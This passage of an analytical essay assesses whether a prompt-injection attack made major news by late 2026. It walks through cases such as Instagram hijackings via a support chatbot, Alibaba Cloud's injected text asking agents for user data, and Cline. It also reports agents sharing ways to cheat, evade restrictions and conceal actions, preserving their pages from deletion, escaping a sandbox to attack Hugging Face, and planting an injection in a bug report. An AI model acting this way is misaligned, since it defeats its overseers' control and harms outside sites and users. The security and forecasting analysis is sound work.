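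Willison (2026) disagreed, writing that the hack "hardly even qualifies". The hackers had asked a support chatbot for help through the usual customer channel, rather than hiding an instruction inside other material.

Meta told Maine that the chatbot had worked as intended, but that a bug in "a separate code path" had stopped the system from checking whether the new email address belonged to the account. A comparison with a web form supports this explanation. If Meta had offered the same service through a form asking for an account name and an email address, without that check, the form would also have sent the reset link to the hacker, and nobody would have called that prompt injection.

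Meta had an interest in protecting the chatbot's reputation, as it had just introduced a similar product for other businesses. It also declined to give Reuters more details, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot had instructions to verify who was asking. Under the broader definitions, the attack would count as direct prompt injection if the chatbot had such instructions and a request got it to ignore them, but not if there were no instructions to override.

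Even then, it wouldn't have been indirect injection, because the hackers were the chatbot's users. OpenAI's definition requires a third party, so it would exclude the case either way.

The experts' descriptions of the problem apply whether or not it is called prompt injection. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Engin Kirda, a professor at Northeastern University, said that scammers who used to target people were now targeting agents. Both seem right, but a working check on the email address would have protected these accounts, and better training against planted instructions probably wouldn't have.

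### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

The Alibaba Cloud case, from the first days of December 2026, was much closer to textbook prompt injection, but it has no known victim and the sender wasn't a criminal.

Alibaba Cloud rents out computing power, and its customers can manage their services by typing commands into an official tool. Many now have an AI agent do this for them. A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX had been using an agent this way for about an hour when requests to several services began to fail. Instead of the normal answers, they returned a 7,153-byte block of English text written for the agent, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

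The text contained a request for the agent to report the computer's login name and public internet address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code and the agent's model. The request also covered the agent's current task, its instructions and the tools it could use. ZengLeiPro's requests needed none of this information, and he didn't supply any of it.

To check whether somebody had tampered with his connection, he then repeated the requests with a separate program, which confirmed that the replies came from a server with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own address. The strange text appeared only when a request carried the exact string the official tool uses to identify itself, and small changes to that string brought back ordinary errors. However, these results came from one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

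Alibaba Cloud admitted on 2 December that it had sent the text. It said the message was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by an unusually high rate of requests from an agent, and that it would use the answers only for security. It promised to use such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop writing them as prompts. The explanation doesn't quite fit ZengLeiPro's tests, in which a single request brought the text back, though his setup might already have been flagged because of his earlier hour of activity.

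This case closely matches the usual definition of indirect injection, because a tool result contained instructions that served the sender, possibly at the user's expense. A valid certificate shows only who sent a message, not whether an agent should follow the instructions in it. This applies even to a reply from a customer's own cloud provider, which one could argue isn't "untrusted" text. Email from a colleague raises the same problem.

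The sender's motive is less unusual than it seems, because many website owners surveyed by Khodayari and colleagues also wanted to expose visiting AI. But Alibaba Cloud asked for information from its customers' computers.

Nothing The Hacker News reviewed shows that any agent sent the data, and Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any. Its admission still makes the case unusually clear, because in most suspected cases, who sent the injection is the hardest thing to establish.

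### The cases side by side

| Case | Prompt injection? | In the wild? | Harm? | Known coverage | Who named injection as the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Yes | No, a demonstration | None known | Business and specialist press | The researchers |
| Hidden text in papers, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | None shown | Nikkei, The Guardian | Schneier |
| Hidden text in CVs, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Possibly to rival applicants | New York Times, The Independent | The Independent |
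| Cline, February 2026 | Very probably | Yes | Unwanted software, about 4,000 downloads | Specialist press | Independent researchers |
| Instagram accounts, June 2026 | Disputed | Yes | At least 20,225 people's accounts compromised | New York Times, Reuters | Experts, but Meta blames a bug |
| Alibaba Cloud, December 2026 | Yes | Yes | None known | Specialist press | The Hacker News |

Each case falls short of the predicted incident for a different reason. EchoLeak had no real attacker, nobody has shown that the hidden text in papers harmed anyone, and the intruder in the Cline case did little damage. The Instagram hijackings had real attackers, victims and damage, but it isn't clear that they involved prompt injection.

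The predicted incident had not happened by 4 December 2026 under the strict readings. Under the loose ones, if mere embarrassments such as DPD's are excluded, it happened on 3 June 2026, when Reuters connected the Instagram hijackings with prompt injection. The strict answer is closer to what the forecasters were describing. Most of them meant an outsider's text taking over somebody's agent, and the forecaster who had predicted a headline incident most often rejected the Instagram case.

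Willison's forecast for 2026 is narrower and concerns only the security of coding agents. The Cline attack is the only case in the table that involves such an agent and has identifiable victims. But Willison evidently didn't think that it or the Instagram hijackings fulfilled his forecast, because in August he was still hoping to be proved wrong. A report on the Cline attack in the Washington Post or on the BBC would change its entry for coverage, but 4,000 unwanted downloads would still not amount to a Challenger disaster.

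Alibaba Cloud's messages reached the kind of agent a developer might use for programming, so they are closer to the type of incident he forecast. They caused no known damage. On 4 December, with 27 days left, the forecast had not come true.

### Agents that made news without an attacker

Meanwhile, AI agents had made headlines for misbehaving without an outsider directing them. On 4 September 2026 Reuters reported that agents belonging to OpenAI had taken over part of DseWiki, a small German-language reference site for programmers. The Chinese technology publication GeekPark (2026) summarised the report the next day.

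Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd had searched the internet in late August for signs of unauthorised activity by agents. They found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, dating back to May. The agents had used the site to exchange advice on how to cheat at their tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and conceal what they had done. When an administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order in June, the agents made backups, and one gave its page a name beginning with ZZZ so that it would be among the last deleted.

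This incident has several features of the predicted one. Agents acted against their owner's wishes on a real website, strangers had to clean up after them, and a major news agency reported it. But no outsider had planted instructions to hijack the agents. If an agent followed another's advice, that would have been fairly close to a prompt injection, because the advice was text from a public page. GeekPark emphasised the danger that other visiting agents might pick up instructions this way, but gave no example of one that had.

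GeekPark also described a more serious case from July. During an internal security test, an OpenAI agent escaped from its isolated environment and spent four days attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and no human was directing it. The incident would fulfill a prediction that an AI agent would do something alarming, but not a prediction that an attacker would use planted text to make it do so.

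A third case, also from July, combines both kinds of story. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and in 19 of 122 attempts its agents turned to real targets on the live internet. In the worst attempt, as Willison describes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. One of its methods was to hide a prompt injection for other coding agents in a bug report. An AI had written an injection and used it in the wild, but the attack failed and the institute knew of no real harm.

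The general prediction that AI agents would cause newsworthy trouble has come true. A forecast that named prompt injection as the cause was more likely to be wrong, because agents can also do damage in other ways. A reader who remembers only that experts warned about AI agents may give the forecast credit for events it didn't predict.

### What could hide a true case

The strict verdict covers only what is publicly known. A breach that made the news may already have begun with a prompt injection without the reporters or even the victim realizing it. Such a case would meet every condition except the fifth.

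Logs are one obstacle to establishing what happened. Nobody has published logs that show Cline's agent obeying the bug report, and in the Instagram case Meta said it couldn't determine what information the hackers had viewed or stolen. A company can also have too many logs to analyse easily. GeekPark reports that OpenAI spent three million hours of processor time analysing seven billion log entries from the attack on Hugging Face. Few victims of an ordinary data theft could afford a similar analysis.

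Many attacks also have more than one cause. Even if Cline's intruder got in through the bug-report agent, an investigator could accurately describe the case as a stolen credential and never mention AI. The choice of description matters a lot. In its notice, Meta described a hijacking by chatbot as a bug in a code path. That may well be the right description, but Meta also had the most to lose from blaming the chatbot.

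Companies have no general duty to publish an attacker's technique, and breach notices are mainly meant to tell people that their data may be at risk. The figure of 20,225 became public through a notice to Maine, where 30 of those people lived, and by then the hijackings had gone on for about six weeks. Meta gave a cause, but another company could describe the same sort of event as "unauthorised access" without explaining how it happened.

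A company may say nothing about an incident when nobody's personal data is involved. According to GeekPark, OpenAI had known about the activity on DseWiki for weeks and chosen not to disclose it, and the story came out because two outsiders went looking. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI investigators had wanted to examine such behaviour more deeply but met resistance from other departments, including the lawyers. OpenAI denied this.

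Together, these obstacles can shrink the public record much more than any one of them would alone. If half of all victims notice the harm, half of those have usable logs, and half of those publish what they find, only one case in eight would be publicly identifiable as prompt injection. These fractions are invented, and a very large theft would attract more investigators than a small one.

Even a published case can be hard to find, because reporters often use other words. The Guardian's headline about academic papers used "AI text prompts", and Smithsonian magazine's used "secret messages". Isaac and Tan reported the whole Instagram story without the term "prompt injection", but Reuters used it for the same events. A search for the term would therefore miss a clear example in one newspaper and return a doubtful one from a news agency.

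## What does a missed forecast show?

A forecaster who expected a prompt injection attack to make major news in 2025 could have been wrong for several reasons, any one of which would have been enough. When Jagielski polled researchers on the worst prompt injection of that year, he pointed out that any answer combined five predictions: where companies would deploy models, how far people would trust them to act, whether defences would work, whether attackers would bother, and how to compare one kind of harm with another.

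### Several predictions in one

In the invented figures below, each condition is likely if the ones above it hold. Jagielski's question about comparing harms becomes a question of whether the damage is bad enough for national news. A forecast about headlines also needs a sixth condition, that somebody finds the cause and makes it public.

| Condition | Chance, if those above hold | Chance that all so far hold |
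|---|---|---|
| Companies deploy agents that can reach something valuable | 90% | 90% |
| People let those agents act without checking every step | 80% | 72% |
| Defences fail on at least one widely used agent | 80% | 58% |
| A criminal makes a serious attempt | 70% | 40% |
| The damage is bad enough for national news | 70% | 28% |
| Somebody traces it to prompt injection and says so publicly | 70% | 20% |

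A person who finds every condition in this table plausible should still put the odds at four to one against the incident. This is easy to overlook because specialists usually argue about one condition at a time. Watching a researcher hijack an email assistant, for example, provides strong evidence for the third condition but hardly any for the fourth.

The method can also mislead in the other direction. Anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, particularly if they forget that the steps go together. Agents with more valuable access attract more criminals, for example, so the 70% for a serious attempt should be higher in a world where the first two conditions hold than it would be otherwise. And there is more than one route to a headline. If coding agents, email assistants and shopping agents each offered a separate 20% chance, the chance of an incident through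 at least one of them would be

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Many of these products run on the same few models, so their chances aren't independent, and the true figure would fall between 20% and 49%.

The doubters in Jagielski's poll mostly expected the forecast to fail because people wouldn't trust agents enough or criminals wouldn't be interested. Jagielski also listed the possibility that models "just being dumb" would do more harm than prompt injection. That reason looks good in hindsight, since several of the most alarming agent stories of 2026 involved no attacker, but it doesn't explain why attackers stayed away.

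### Four explanations for the wait

Criminals may simply have had easier ways to make money. If so, they would experiment with prompt injection but keep their main business going until hijacking an agent became easier than fooling a person. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes a similar pattern, in which criminals widely use language models to write and vary their own attacks but show much less interest in attacking other people's AI. Proofpoint's explanation, which it labels as speculation, is that criminals have little reason to change while targeting people still works so well.

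Calendar invitations show how small the gain from switching from phishing links to prompt injection can be. Customers of Tycoon, a phishing service that has since been disrupted, often sent invitations with links to fake login pages. The new tools on sale instead put instructions for an AI assistant in the invitation. The victim no longer has to click on anything, but plenty of people still click on links. The criminal also now depends on the victim having an assistant that reads the calendar, obeys the text and can send something useful out.

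Google similarly describes attackers as weighing the effort of an attack against its benefits. It adds that prompt injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and that hijacked systems often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. The Instagram hijackings also fit this account, whether or not they count as prompt injection, because criminals were willing to exploit a chatbot once they only had to ask it for someone's account.

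A second explanation is that agents had too little access to be worth attacking. If so, incidents should appear first in the field that gives agents the most access, which is software, and spread as other fields catch up. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 study in which software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that agents made through Anthropic's public service. Customer service, sales, finance and online shopping each accounted for no more than a few per cent. The Cline compromise, the best example of a harmful injection so far, involved a coding agent.

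These figures cover one company's customers and count actions, so they are little help in judging assistants that mostly read. Microsoft's Copilot could already search mailboxes and company files when Aim attacked it in early 2025. So even then, lack of access was a weak explanation for the absence of major data thefts, though it was a good one for the absence of major thefts of money.

Limited access has become a much weaker obstacle for attacks on coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. If access had been the only obstacle, there should have been more cases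 like Cline's by the end of 2026.

Developers would most like the explanation to be better defences. Defences can't explain why the earlier forecasts missed, because researchers were breaking one well-known product after another in 2023 and 2024 while criminals weren't. They may partly explain why the forecast attacks didn't happen in 2026, since leading models now resist most known attacks, but Constantin reported that four research teams still broke AI agents within ten days in July. If defences were stopping criminals, we would also expect many failed attacks on the leading products and successful ones on products with weaker protection, where thwarted criminals would go next. Nobody outside the companies has seen logs full of failed criminal attempts, and there seems to have been no wave of attacks on the less protected products.

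The last possibility is that incidents happened and nobody noticed them. In that case, people who gain access to new records should keep finding old cases. This has happened occasionally. An outsider reconstructed the attack on Cline from an archive, and two other outsiders found the OpenAI agents on DseWiki months after the agents arrived. Google's survey covers only public web pages, and Google warns that the low sophistication it found might be "only part of the bigger picture".

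Hidden incidents could more easily explain why predicted data thefts haven't come to light than why predicted thefts of money haven't. But they wouldn't make a forecast of major news correct, because that forecast required the public to find out. At most, they would show that the forecaster was right about the danger.

The record suggests that the forecasts missed mainly because attackers had easier methods. Lack of access also explains much of the miss before 2026, and better defences explain some of it since. The first two explanations are the least reassuring, because both conditions can change quickly. Criminals can now rent injection tools, and Zscaler has found web pages that try to get agents to pay. Proofpoint and Google both expect attacks to increase for these reasons.

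### Normalisation of deviance

Johann Rehberger argues that the wait for a headline-grabbing case itself adds to the danger. Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection without such a case, then recommended Rehberger's essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, in a post of the same title.

The phrase comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An organisation breaks one of its own safety rules and nothing bad happens. After enough uneventful repetitions, breaking the rule becomes normal practice, and nobody feels they are taking a risk. Rehberger thinks companies are doing this with language models. They know a model's output is unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence what it reads, but they let it take actions that matter. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they check less. In Rehberger's words,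 they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

The Challenger case shows how reasonable each step can look. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, describes how hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets on earlier flights. The designers had not expected any erosion. On one flight it went a third of the way through the ring's radius. A test had shown that a ring failed only when cut through a full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compares this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge hasn't fallen down, but it has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack.

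NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman noted that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Experiments support the idea that near misses can encourage risk-taking. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options. They felt safer, though they hadn't necessarily concluded that failure was less likely. Willison's growing ease with his own coding agents fits this pattern.

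A near miss doesn't always have this effect. Later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people underestimate a danger when they see the near miss as a disaster that did not occur (abstract quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). So the way a company describes an event like EchoLeak may matter. Of the true descriptions it could give, "No customers were affected" is the most likely to make people relax.

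There is some direct evidence about AI agents. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let about 20% of their sessions run without approving individual actions, and that the figure passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. In Anthropic's study, paid developers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. Users of the real product approve 97% of such requests.

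Not all of this is deviance. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users, so some of them have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's account republished in The Greek Courier, adds that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, and some people may just be changing a setting they never liked. When the agent presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them, which suggests they are still paying attention. The fall from 17% to 5% happened within a single session, so it may reflect boredom more than a growing belief that the agent is safe.

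Rehberger's claim that uneventful use leads to riskier use is therefore plausible and partly supported. Its implications for a forecast are less clear.

### Can the argument ever lose?

Rehberger's argument would explain a disaster, but it also seems to get stronger if six more months pass without one, because people will have become more careless. A critic can fairly complain that no number of missed forecasts would ever count against it.

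Feynman's appendix suggests a reply. He accepted that if the true chance of failure were 1 in 100,000, a long run of perfect flights would show little except that the chance was low. But if the chance were much higher, the flights would show "troubles, near failures, and possible actual failures" within a reasonable number of trials. The shuttle flights had shown such troubles, and NASA could learn more about the risk from the eroded rings than from the successful flights.

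Flaws like EchoLeak, the self-copying Word documents and the attack on Cline would be the equivalent of eroded rings here. In each case, a protection that someone was relying on failed, and the damage was small because a researcher found the flaw or the intruder showed restraint. The argument would be weaker if such cases became rare while agents gained more access, or if people no longer relaxed their controls with experience, and both can be checked without waiting for a disaster.

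The argument can be wrong, but not about a date, because it doesn't imply one. It gives a reason to distrust a quiet period, but no reason to expect that period to end in the next six months in particular. A forecaster who uses it to defend a missed deadline has switched from the question of when an attack will make major news to the question of whether one ever will.

Quiet periods are also some evidence that major attacks are less likely, which people who make this argument tend to understate. Feynman wrote that in Russian roulette, surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next". That is true for a player who knows that the gun contains a bullet, but a player who doesn't know how many chambers are loaded has a little more reason after each click to think that few of them are.

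### What six misses are worth

By his own account, Willison's half-yearly predictions over three years come to about six misses. How much should they change anyone's mind?

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a headline incident in any half-year is equally likely to be 50%, 20% or 5%. The expected chance for the first half-year is the average, 25%.

Now six half-years pass without an incident. The probability of this is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, if the chance of an incident is 50% each time, and 0.95⁶, or about 74%, if the chance is 5%. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting weight by the corresponding probability, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

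| Chance per half-year | Starting weight | Probability of six misses | Weight after six misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 26.2% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 33.3% | 73.5% | 72.6% |

The expected chance for the seventh half-year is

0.015 × 50% + 0.259 × 20% + 0.726 × 5% ≈ 10%

The misses have nearly eliminated the most alarming possibility and cut the forecast by more than half, but with these weights, the chance of at least one incident over the following three years is still about 40%.

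What a missed forecast shows depends on which probabilities the forecaster considered. Someone who had allowed only 50% and 20% would still expect a 22% chance after six misses, because the misses can't raise the probability of a value that was never considered. Misses also count more heavily against a confident forecaster. If "very confident" meant 80% each time, the probability of being wrong six times running was 0.2⁶, about 1 in 15,600, so it is much more plausible that the confidence was too high.

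### When the number of agents keeps growing

The calculation uses the same probability of an attack making major news for every half-year, but that probability clearly wasn't constant. In 2023 hardly anyone had an agent that could do much. In a study of usage up to April 2026, Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

Suppose that the number of agents worth attacking doubles every half-year, and that the expected number of incidents doubles with it. Call the exposure in the coming half-year 1. The exposure in the previous six was then

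1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 = 63/64

Three quiet years at the old levels contain slightly less evidence than one quiet half-year at the new level.

Suppose the 50%, 20% and 5% in the earlier example are instead the chances for the coming half-year, and the chances were smaller in every previous half-year. After six misses, the weights are about 22%, 36% and 42%, and the expected chance is 20%, which is twice the earlier answer and only slightly below the starting point of 25%.

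This is the best defence of someone who keeps renewing the prediction. Growth in the number of agents can excuse the early misses and justify a high forecast now. But if the danger was so much smaller in 2023 and 2024, the forecaster shouldn't have been confident then.

The two examples, 10% and 20%, differ only in an assumption about growth, but other things have changed too. If developers halve the success rate of attacks every half-year while the number of agents doubles, the chance of an attack making major news stays constant. Attackers' interest could raise or lower that chance. Nobody has measured all three factors well enough to know how the chance changes over time, so a forecast for the coming half-year needs a wide range.

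### Why most of the forecasts can't be scored

A prediction without a date can never fail, because the event could still happen later. Proofpoint's researchers report a widely held opinion among their colleagues that it is "only a matter of time" before criminals use prompt injection in earnest. This could be sensible advice for companies deciding what to prepare for, but an incident in either 2027 or 2041 would confirm the prediction.

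Renewing a dated prediction can have the same result. Someone who keeps predicting an incident every six months will eventually be right if it ever happens, and people are likely to remember the last forecast better than the earlier ones. Willison has been unusually open about his misses. Judging his record fairly would require counting each forecast separately, including those he made in passing on podcasts.

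The usual way to do that is a Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The score for one forecast is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster's score is the average over all their forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible, while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Take three imaginary forecasters who each make seven half-yearly forecasts, with an incident only in the seventh.

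| Probability given each time | Score for each of six misses | Score when it happens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.554 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.124 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.143 |

Newspapers will credit the first forecaster with predicting the event, but that forecaster has by far the worst score. The second and third forecasters have nearly the same score, even though the third ruled out the event that then happened. Seven forecasts of a rare event are too few to tell a good forecaster from a stubborn one, so it would help to also ask about more frequent events, such as smaller losses.

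A Brier score requires a probability, a deadline and an agreed outcome. Willison's forecasts have no probabilities, and anyone who converts "very confident" to 80% is guessing. No other specific forecast of a prompt injection incident has all three on record either, so none of these forecasts can be scored this way.

### Headlines and harm

News coverage is a poor measure of harm, though it is attractive as a test because anyone can check it. The Guardian reported on hidden requests for praise in academic papers, which had no known victims, while coverage of the attack on Cline stayed mostly in the specialist press. The Instagram hijackings had thousands of victims, but the involvement of a dormant Obama White House account surely drew some of the coverage.

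Editors choose stories that are new, surprising or about somebody famous. The first theft of $1 million by prompt injection would probably be big news, but the fiftieth might not be, even though the total harm by then would be fifty times greater. A $1 million loss split evenly among a hundred people in different countries might never become a story.

Counting incidents in a database avoids some of this but has its own problems. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) links a surge in recorded AI incidents to wider use of AI. A count can therefore rise because more people use agents, even if each agent is as safe as before. Counting also gives a leaked inbox the same weight as a ruined company.

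Financial loss is a better measure where there is any. John Kirchenbauer, who took part in the ICLR poll, said that it at least has "concrete units", unlike influence over people's opinions. Jagielski thought that such influence shouldn't be ignored just because it is hard to measure. He is right, but a question that includes influence will be very hard to resolve. It seems better to ask about losses, require press coverage only as a sign that the evidence is public, and accept that the answer leaves out some harm.

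### A question that could be resolved

The following draft covers the calendar year 2027.

**Will a prompt injection attack during 2027 cause at least $1 million in losses, with major news organisations reporting it?**

- **Date:** The attack must take place between 1 January and 31 December 2027. Evidence and news reports may appear until 30 June 2028.
- **Cause:** An agent in real use followed an instruction in material it was given to read, and the loss resulted. Someone other than the agent's user or owner must have planted the instruction. It does not count if the attacker was simply a customer making requests, or if the agent ran hostile code without following an instruction.
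- **Evidence:** The victim, a court, a government agency or an investigator who has examined the relevant records must state publicly that this was how the attack worked. An outside expert's opinion in a news story is not enough.
- **Loss:** Victims of the attack must together have lost at least $1 million. This includes stolen money, stolen cryptocurrency at its value on the day, and documented repair costs. It excludes falls in share prices, prizes, and losses in tests that the owner had authorised.
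- **Outlets:** At least two of the Associated Press, Reuters, Agence France-Presse, the BBC, the New York Times, the Washington Post, The Guardian and the Financial Times must publish their own reporting on the attack and describe its cause, in whatever words. A reprint does not count as a second report.
- **Judge:** Three people decide by majority before 31 July 2028. The organiser names them before the question opens, and none of them may have published a forecast on the subject or work for a company that sells AI or security products. If the evidence does not meet every rule, the answer is No.

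The $1 million figure comes from Willison's example of the story that hadn't yet appeared. The organiser could also ask the question with a $10 million threshold, the figure Yiming Zhang used in 2025 for all damage combined. The difference between the two answers would show whether forecasters expected a modest theft or a catastrophe. The list of outlets is a more specific version of Pluto's test.

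None of the cases so far would have counted as a Yes. The Instagram hijackings don't qualify because of their cause, however large the losses were, and the losses in the other cases were far too small. Rehberger's disputed attack on Claude Code would also be ruled out by its cause, even if a criminal had used it to steal a large sum. Some readers will find that absurd, but the rule settles what counts before a loss occurs.

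The strict rules on evidence make a No more likely. A $5 million loss would not count if the company described it only as "unauthorised access". The extra six months for evidence help a little, since outsiders took weeks to reconstruct the attack on Cline and a court case could take much longer. The question also leaves out data thefts with no measurable cost, which would need a companion question about the number of people affected. A No in July 2028 would mean that nobody had publicly established such a loss, though the companies holding the logs might still know of one.
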